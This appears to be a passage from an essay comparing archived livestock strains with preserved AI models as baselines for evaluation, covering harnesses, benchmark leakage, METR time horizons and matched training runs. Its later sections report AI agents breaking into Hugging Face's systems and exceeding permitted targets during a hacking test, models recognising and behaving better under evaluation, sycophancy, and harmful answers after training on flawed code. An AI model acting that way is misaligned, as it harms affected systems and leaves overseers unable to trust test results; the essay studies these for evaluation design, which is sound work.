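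Researchers can also use instruments that did not exist when the strain was founded. For example, the DNA comparison of old and modern Holsteins depended on a glass chip that reads thousands of genetic markers at once (O'Brien, 2009, *ARS Scientists Study Holstein Milk Production, Fertility*). Milk and breeding records from 1964 could not have provided this genetic information.

An archive is useful even for traits that breeders did record, because recording methods change. Aviagen replaced its X-ray device with a more accurate one in 2007, and the recorded incidence of tibial dyschondroplasia rose, an increase that Kapell and colleagues link to the new device. Before 2010, the company X-rayed only males that had passed earlier checks and had no visible leg defects. That year it began to include all the males of one line. These records therefore don't measure how common the defect was in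 the whole population. Researchers could use the same device to examine every bird in an archived strain and a modern one.

Before 2015, most researchers felt for keel fractures through the skin, and they did not agree on what counted as a fracture. The hens from those surveys are no longer available to X-ray, but researchers can X-ray living hens from a conserved line.

Such measurements can also correct beliefs about a harm, as Alberta's did for the belief that selection has steadily made chickens fatter.

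### What the trials can miss

Comparing archived and modern livestock reveals a harm only if someone looks for it. Jones, Anderson and Davis compared three old Ottawa strains with a modern Leghorn, but they concentrated on eggs, feed, body weight and deaths, which could not show how many hens had a broken keel. Germany had kept the G11 line since 1965, more than fifty years before Eusemann and colleagues published their X-rays of its keels.

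A study of adult birds alone could underestimate tibial dyschondroplasia. According to Mercer, the abnormal cartilage is largest at six to eight weeks and usually disappears by 12 to 14 weeks, although the bone may stay deformed.

Broiler trials have the opposite weakness, because most end around slaughter age and miss harms in adult breeding stock. Even the North Carolina trials lasted only 12 weeks, but the parents of commercial broilers have to live long enough to lay eggs. Toscano and colleagues cite a study that found keel fractures in up to 55 percent of broiler breeders housed with perches. A 12-week trial cannot show whether selection contributed to these fractures.

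Extending a broiler trial to adulthood would be difficult because farmers restrict the feed of modern breeding birds. Giving both strains unlimited feed would make the modern birds unusually heavy, and restricting both could leave the older strain underfed. Researchers would need to raise each strain on both feeding regimes and record hunger as well as disease. INRA's work with sows shows the value of following adults, since researchers found the shorter productive life of the 1998 group only because they kept the sows for several litters.

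The results also tend to arrive late. Ottawa's geneticists founded their 1950s strain more than a decade before farms first reported tibial dyschondroplasia, but the North Carolina comparison appeared 24 years after those reports, when Aviagen had already been X-raying birds for four years.

Regular comparisons could shorten the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defect affects 2 percent of birds in both strains at first, that its rate in the modern strain rises by one percentage point a year, and that researchers examine 200 birds of each strain every year.

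1. After four years, the rates are 2 percent and 6 percent, a gap of 4 percentage points.
2. The standard error of the gap is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 200) = 0.019, or about 2 percentage points.
3. The gap is about twice its standard error, so that year's comparison has roughly an even chance of being statistically significant.

With 800 birds of each strain, the chance would already be above 50% after two years. A breeding company could then change its selection while the defect was still uncommon, provided its staff were checking for it.

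## Archived models as baselines in AI evaluation

AI developers can compare old and new models much as researchers compare old and new livestock. An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts during training. Between releases, a developer changes both the training and the software that runs the model, and test makers revise their questions. If a new model scores higher than its predecessor did a year earlier, or misbehaves more often, testers can't tell from the two results which change was responsible. They can learn more if somebody has preserved the old model, by running it again beside the new one.

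### Held-out tests and held-out baselines

AI researchers already hold things back from training, usually the questions in a held-out test, so that a model cannot score well by remembering the answers. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes puzzle tests for AI, publishes some tasks and keeps two other sets private. It sends one, the semi-private set, to companies' models over the internet. The companies agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties can use the other, fully private set.

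A held-out baseline is an earlier release or a less trained version of a model, kept for retesting. A held-out test shows whether a score reflects ability rather than memory, but testers also need the previous model to see what has changed since then. Similarly, researchers needed 1950s chickens as well as an X-ray device to see what selection had changed in modern breeds.

Researchers can also use an archived model to check whether a test has leaked. In a hypothetical example, an archived model answers 40 percent of an old public test correctly and a new model answers 80 percent. Researchers then write new questions of the same kind, and the archived model scores 38 percent on them while the new model scores 68 percent.

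1. The archived model lost 2 points. Its training ended before the old test appeared, so it could not have memorised the answers. The fresh questions are probably a little harder.
2. The new model lost 12 points. Harder questions explain 2 of them, and the other 10 suggest that some old questions had leaked into its training data.
3. The real improvement is therefore about 30 points instead of 40.

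The calculation assumes that the fresh questions are harder by the same amount for both models. Without the archived model, researchers could not tell how much of the 12-point drop came from leakage rather than difficulty. ARC Prize looks for leakage by comparing scores on its public and semi-private sets, but the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in the first version of its test and harder in the third.

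The way test makers choose questions can put an old model at a disadvantage. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam filtered out questions that the best models of the day could answer. Suppose two equally good models each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, but not the same half. If the test makers drop every question the first model got right, it scores zero on the remaining 500, while the second scores well above zero. A fair baseline is therefore a model that the test makers did not use to choose the questions.

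### Models as strains and harnesses as feeds

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It includes the prompts, the tools the model can use, the way it manages memory and any limits on attempts. The same model can behave very differently in two harnesses, much as a broiler grows differently on two feeds.

| Livestock trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Strain | Model |
| Feed and other husbandry | Harness |
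| Control strain | Earlier model, saved checkpoint or matched training run |
| Strain-by-feed factorial | Every model tested in every harness |

An earlier released model is the easiest baseline to find, but it usually differs from its successor in many ways. A checkpoint, which is a copy of a model's parameters saved at one point in training, resembles frozen semen from a population's own past because the finished model developed directly from it. A matched training run repeats another run with one ingredient changed, such as a set of training examples. Of these three baselines, only the matched run can directly test whether a particular choice caused a change.

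### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and solve it. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline.

In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published the model's results in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, a process called compaction.

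The headline scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* are 62.7 percent on the Standard harness and 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter. These two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts. Comparing runs at the same effort isolates the harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
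|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

Going from no reasoning effort to the maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter. The effect of effort therefore depended on the harness, though partly because the Provider Adapter score of 96.7 percent left little room to rise. More effort also didn't always raise the score. At low effort in the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 percent, half of what it scored with none. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run instead of averaging several, so readers can't tell from the published scores how much of this is chance.

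The harness therefore matters a great deal for Astra. To find out how much the model itself improved, testers also need an earlier model to compare it with. The obvious choice is GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that Astra replaced.

| Semi-private tasks | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7.8% | Missing |
| **GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort** | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Many people compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this changes both the model and the harness. It is like comparing 1957 chickens on 1957 feed with modern chickens on modern feed. The article admits that the outlet's own launch coverage compared the same two scores. It recommends comparing 7.8 percent with 62.7 percent instead, which is still an eightfold increase.

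### What the missing score would settle

The full change from 7.8 to 98.6 percent is 90.8 points. If the model changes first, Astra adds 54.9 points on the Standard harness, and the Provider Adapter then adds 35.9. The new model accounts for 60 percent of the gain in this order.

As with the chickens, changing the harness first could give a different answer, but that calculation requires Sol's score in the Provider Adapter, and ARC Prize's table for the two harnesses includes no earlier model. If Sol scored 20 percent there, the new model would account for 78.6 points, or 87 percent of the gain. If Sol scored 80 percent, the new model would account for only 20 percent of the gain. The direction of the interaction between model and harness is also unknown. The adapter helped Astra more than it would have helped Sol if Sol's missing score is below 43.7 percent, and less if it is above.

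OpenAI has published a partial substitute, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of the model, Sol, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the public tasks, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

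These figures allow a rough estimate of the missing score:

1. If the better harness adds the same 25 points on the semi-private tasks, Sol would score 7.8 + 25 = 32.8 percent.
2. If it multiplies the score by the same factor, Sol would score 7.8 × 38.3 / 13.3 = 22.5 percent.
3. With the harness counted first, the new model would then account for 65.8 or 76.1 of the 90.8 points, which is 72 or 84 percent.

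Both estimates suggest that most of the gain came from the model, but they apply a result from one set of tasks to another. ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the semi-private tasks because the public ones are harder, yet Sol scored lower on the semi-private tasks. OpenAI also ran the test itself, with its own version of the harness, and had an interest in a high score.

Whether the better harness helped the newer model more also depends on the scale. It added 35.9 points to the score of Astra, the newer model, and 25 to Sol's. In proportion, though, it nearly tripled Sol's score and raised Astra's by only 57 percent. The same disagreement arose when chickens' weight was compared in grams and in percentages.

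Another earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had an official score of 30.16 percent but reportedly did far better in some companies' harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, says that Opus 5 reached 99.95 percent in its harness, and The Next Web reports that the model cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. These claims come from companies that build harnesses, and they would mean less if the companies had used the public games, which anyone can study in advance. But if the results hold up on unseen tasks, an older model can come as close to the maximum score as Astra did, and the test could no longer measure the newer model's gains in such a harness.

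The official harness may also suit some models better than others. ARC Prize defends it as a standard setup that keeps comparisons fair. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it had, even a "provider-neutral" harness could have held back Sol more than Opus 5.

The harness may also have changed between the two tests. OpenAI's description in July emphasises the reasoning the harness discarded, while ARC Prize's in September emphasises the notes a model can keep, though both may describe the same software. Rerunning Sol beside Astra would settle the question, just as retesting the old chickens in 2001 showed that something besides breeding had improved feed conversion. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses on its leaderboard, so later models may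 not be missing a score, but someone still has to rerun the older ones.

### Measuring old models again on a new test

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, already retests old models when it changes its test. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. One way to write such a curve is:

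p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and b = 1, its chance of success on a four-hour task is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent.

This approach can cover models of very different ability if the tasks range widely in length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced it, notes that other tests often cannot meaningfully compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1. METR also ran most models in the same harness, which it modified slightly for o1 and an early version of o1.

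In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks and new software for running them. METR (2026) reports that the time horizon of models released since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the old version of the test (about 4.6-fold growth a year) and every 131 days on the new one (about 6.9-fold). The rate changed because the estimates for older models fell. If METR had tested only new models on the new tasks and compared their scores with the old models' old scores, it would have mixed the effect of changing the test with differences between the models.

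The remeasurement doesn't show exactly what lowered the old models' estimates, because METR changed both the tasks and the software. The same problem arose in North Carolina, where the old and new feeds differed in both recipe and form. The two versions also covered slightly different sets of models, which could have affected the trend.

In March 2026, METR published a study of how its modelling choices affect its time-horizon estimates, and a correction that month lowered the estimates for some recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly six weeks of progress at the January rate. METR could make this correction from stored results without rerunning any model, so records of each attempt are worth keeping along with the models.

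METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may skip some releases because of its limited capacity. Testers can evaluate a skipped model later if it has been preserved and they can still use it.

### New safety tests for old models

Testers can also use an old model to measure a trait that nobody thought to check when the model was released, as INRA did with piglets' umbilical cords. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

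If OpenAI had tested only Astra, a result of 0 percent could have meant that the evaluation was too easy to pass. Sol's 48 percent shows that the evaluation can detect the problem. But this is OpenAI's own result on one evaluation, which was built after a known incident, and it doesn't establish that Astra stays within its permitted scope elsewhere. OpenAI may have trained Astra to avoid this specific kind of behaviour, or Astra may have recognised the test.

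The choice of baseline can also make a new model look better. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi criticises Google for comparing its new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always came out ahead. He thinks the clearest case is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. Developers could avoid suspicion of this by naming the baseline before they run the tests and reporting its results on every measure. Testing several earlier models would be better still, for the same reason that crop researchers grow several varieties from each decade.

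Published scores for older models may be unreliable. According to The Next Web, *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, rose from 5.5 to 11.5 percent because the higher figure came from a level of reasoning effort that customers could not buy. That change alone would roughly halve the ratio of Astra's score to Sol's. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. An outside tester with access to Sol could check which score matches the version that people used.

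### Checkpoints and training stages

Comparing a new model with a released predecessor can show that the new model behaves differently, but not when in training the difference arose. Researchers can find that by testing checkpoints saved during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published results from several checkpoints of one training run. They measured evaluation awareness, or how often the model recognised that it was being tested. The rate rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during the run.

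Because all the checkpoints came from the same run, a difference between model designs can't explain the rise. But many things happen during a run, and the checkpoints alone can't show which of them contributed to the rise. There was also only one run, just as Siegel had only one high-weight line of chickens, and a repeat with a different random starting point might have given a smaller rise.

Researchers can narrow down the cause of a harmful behavior by comparing a model before and after one short stage of training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the new version gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, whereas the original almost never did. Nobody had trained the model to answer that way, so the change was the equivalent of a correlated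 response in livestock breeding.

Betley and colleagues also trained two copies of the model as matched controls, one on secure code and the other on the flawed code with the request changed so that the user wanted it for a security lesson. Neither copy showed the same broad change, so neither extra training on code nor the flawed code itself was enough to cause it. It mattered that the model was giving flawed code to someone who hadn't asked for it. Comparing only the original and final models would not have revealed this.

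Outside researchers rarely get checkpoints of leading commercial models, but some groups publish checkpoints of their own models. EleutherAI, a research nonprofit, released the Pythia models in 2023 with 154 checkpoints for each. It trained models of several sizes on the same data in the same order, so researchers can see when a trait appears and whether it depends on size. But Pythia's largest model has only 12 billion parameters and is far too weak to show many of the harms that worry researchers today. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models.

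If no checkpoint survives, researchers can sometimes retrain an old design, much as maize breeders remake old hybrids from their inbred parents. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained older and newer designs under comparable conditions to find out how much of the progress in language models came from better algorithms. The transformer, the design behind current language models, had a larger advantage over the older LSTM design when both received more computing power. A small experiment would therefore underestimate what the transformer contributes to a large model.

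### Preserving models and the software around them

Retired AI models are easier to preserve than unselected lines of chickens. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. This commitment doesn't give outsiders access to the models. Outside testers normally use a closed model through its developer's interface, and they lose that access when the developer retires the model. If a model's weights are public, anyone who can afford the computers to run it can keep testing it.

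Weights alone may not reproduce the old behaviour. Sol's score on the public puzzles nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, although the weights stayed the same. A useful archive would therefore also include:

- the software that converts text into the model's input and runs the model
- the instructions and safeguards that the developer added to the public version
- the settings for reasoning effort, randomness and numerical precision
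- the harness, including any tools and memory features.

ARC Prize publishes its testing software and recordings of how models played ARC-AGI-3, which covers part of this list. But the Provider Adapter relies on OpenAI's services. It passes along Astra's hidden reasoning in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and OpenAI's software does the compaction. If OpenAI switched off those services, someone with Astra's weights and ARC Prize's software might still be unable to reproduce the 99.9 percent score.

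Developers could check an archive by saving the model's answers to a set of prompts at release and rerunning the prompts each year. Small differences in how computers order their calculations can change an answer, so testers could compare average scores and the frequency of particular behaviours rather than require exact matches. If these shifted, something in the supporting software would probably have changed, because the archived weights are fixed.

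The archive must also contain the version that was originally tested. According to The Next Web, critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 scores from an internal version of the model instead of the public one. If they were right, a later test of the public weights could not reproduce those scores, however well the weights had been preserved.

### Where the parallel fails

Unlike living animals, stored weights don't drift, become inbred or adapt to the laboratory. Testers can also make exact copies and run each copy in a different harness, which would be like raising the same chicken on two feeds.

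Running the copies can still be expensive. At retail prices, Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. The twelve runs that ARC Prize reported, covering six effort levels in two harnesses, cost about $359,000 in total, more than five times the yearly cost of keeping Alberta's old chicken lines. Every run exceeded the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's policy. Short question-and-answer tests cost far less, but detecting the harms that agents cause over long tasks requires long tests.

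An old model may also be too weak to show a harm. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so its results cannot show how it would behave after mastering the games. A model that lacks the skill to break into a computer will never do so, even if it would try at every opportunity. If its successor breaks in, the developer may have made the new model more willing, more able or both.

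Testers can partly separate willingness from ability by counting attempts as well as successes, or by using tasks that are easy enough for both models. Impossible tasks, like some in OpenAI's evaluation after the Hugging Face attack, remove part of the difference between the models, since neither can succeed by legitimate means. Giving the old model better tools may also help, although this changes the harness. None of these methods fully equalises the models, because a weak model may not identify an unauthorised route.

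A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when comparing the leg health of modern and older broilers. Zvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon shows much more of this evaluation awareness than its predecessors, and that the evidence on how much it affects the results is mixed. If a new model recognises tests more often than the archived one, a fall in measured misbehaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. Rerunning the archived model doesn't remove this bias, so testers would have to make the test harder to recognise and see whether the gap between the models changes.

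Repeated runs can also make results seem more certain than they are. METR's eight attempts per task reduce the error in measuring one model, but they don't show how another model trained from the same recipe would have behaved. Similarly, raising more birds of one strain doesn't show how a separately founded strain would have turned out. Developers seldom train a large model twice, so they usually have the equivalent of one strain from each year.

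### What a matched control run would add

Testing a new model against its predecessor cannot show which development change caused a difference in behavior, even if the predecessor is perfectly preserved. Developers change the training data, the model's design, the amount of computing power and the safety training between releases, often all at once. If the new model deceives its users more often, the comparison shows only that some change, or a combination of changes, was responsible. Developers can test one change at a time with matched control runs.

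Suppose that a developer suspects a set of training tasks in which the model earns a reward for finishing, and that these tasks form the last stage of training. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. Save a checkpoint just before the last stage.
2. Train one copy with the suspected tasks.
3. Train another copy for the same length of time with other tasks in their place.
4. Test both copies, and the checkpoint, in the same harnesses.

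If only the copy trained on the suspected tasks becomes more deceptive, those tasks are the likely cause. Comparing both copies with the checkpoint also shows whether further training changes the model regardless of the tasks. Testing the models in two harnesses would reveal a harm that appears only when the new training is combined with a particular harness, as tibial dyschondroplasia did when modern chickens ate modern feed.

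Comparing one copy of each kind gives weak evidence, because the suspected copy would be the more deceptive one half the time by chance. With three copies of each, the suspected copies would be the three most deceptive only 5 percent of the time by chance, because there are 20 equally likely ways to divide six results into two groups of three. The copies must be trained with different random choices, such as the order of the examples, because identical runs would add no information.

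The cost depends on how early in training the suspected ingredient enters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a whole training run costs $100 million and its last stage $10 million. If the ingredient enters in the last stage, a single control adds $10 million, or 10 percent. Training three copies with the ingredient and three without it adds $50 million, because the developer already has one of the six and must repeat the last stage five times. If the ingredient is in the data used at the start of training, each extra copy costs the full $100 million.

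Developers could run the experiment on smaller models first. At a hundredth of the cost, the five extra copies of the last stage would cost $500,000. A harm that needs greater ability may not appear in small models, as Gundlach's results for algorithms suggest, so a negative result would not show that the ingredient is harmless. If the harm did appear, the developer could change the training before paying for the full-sized model, then use one control run at full size to check whether the change had worked.
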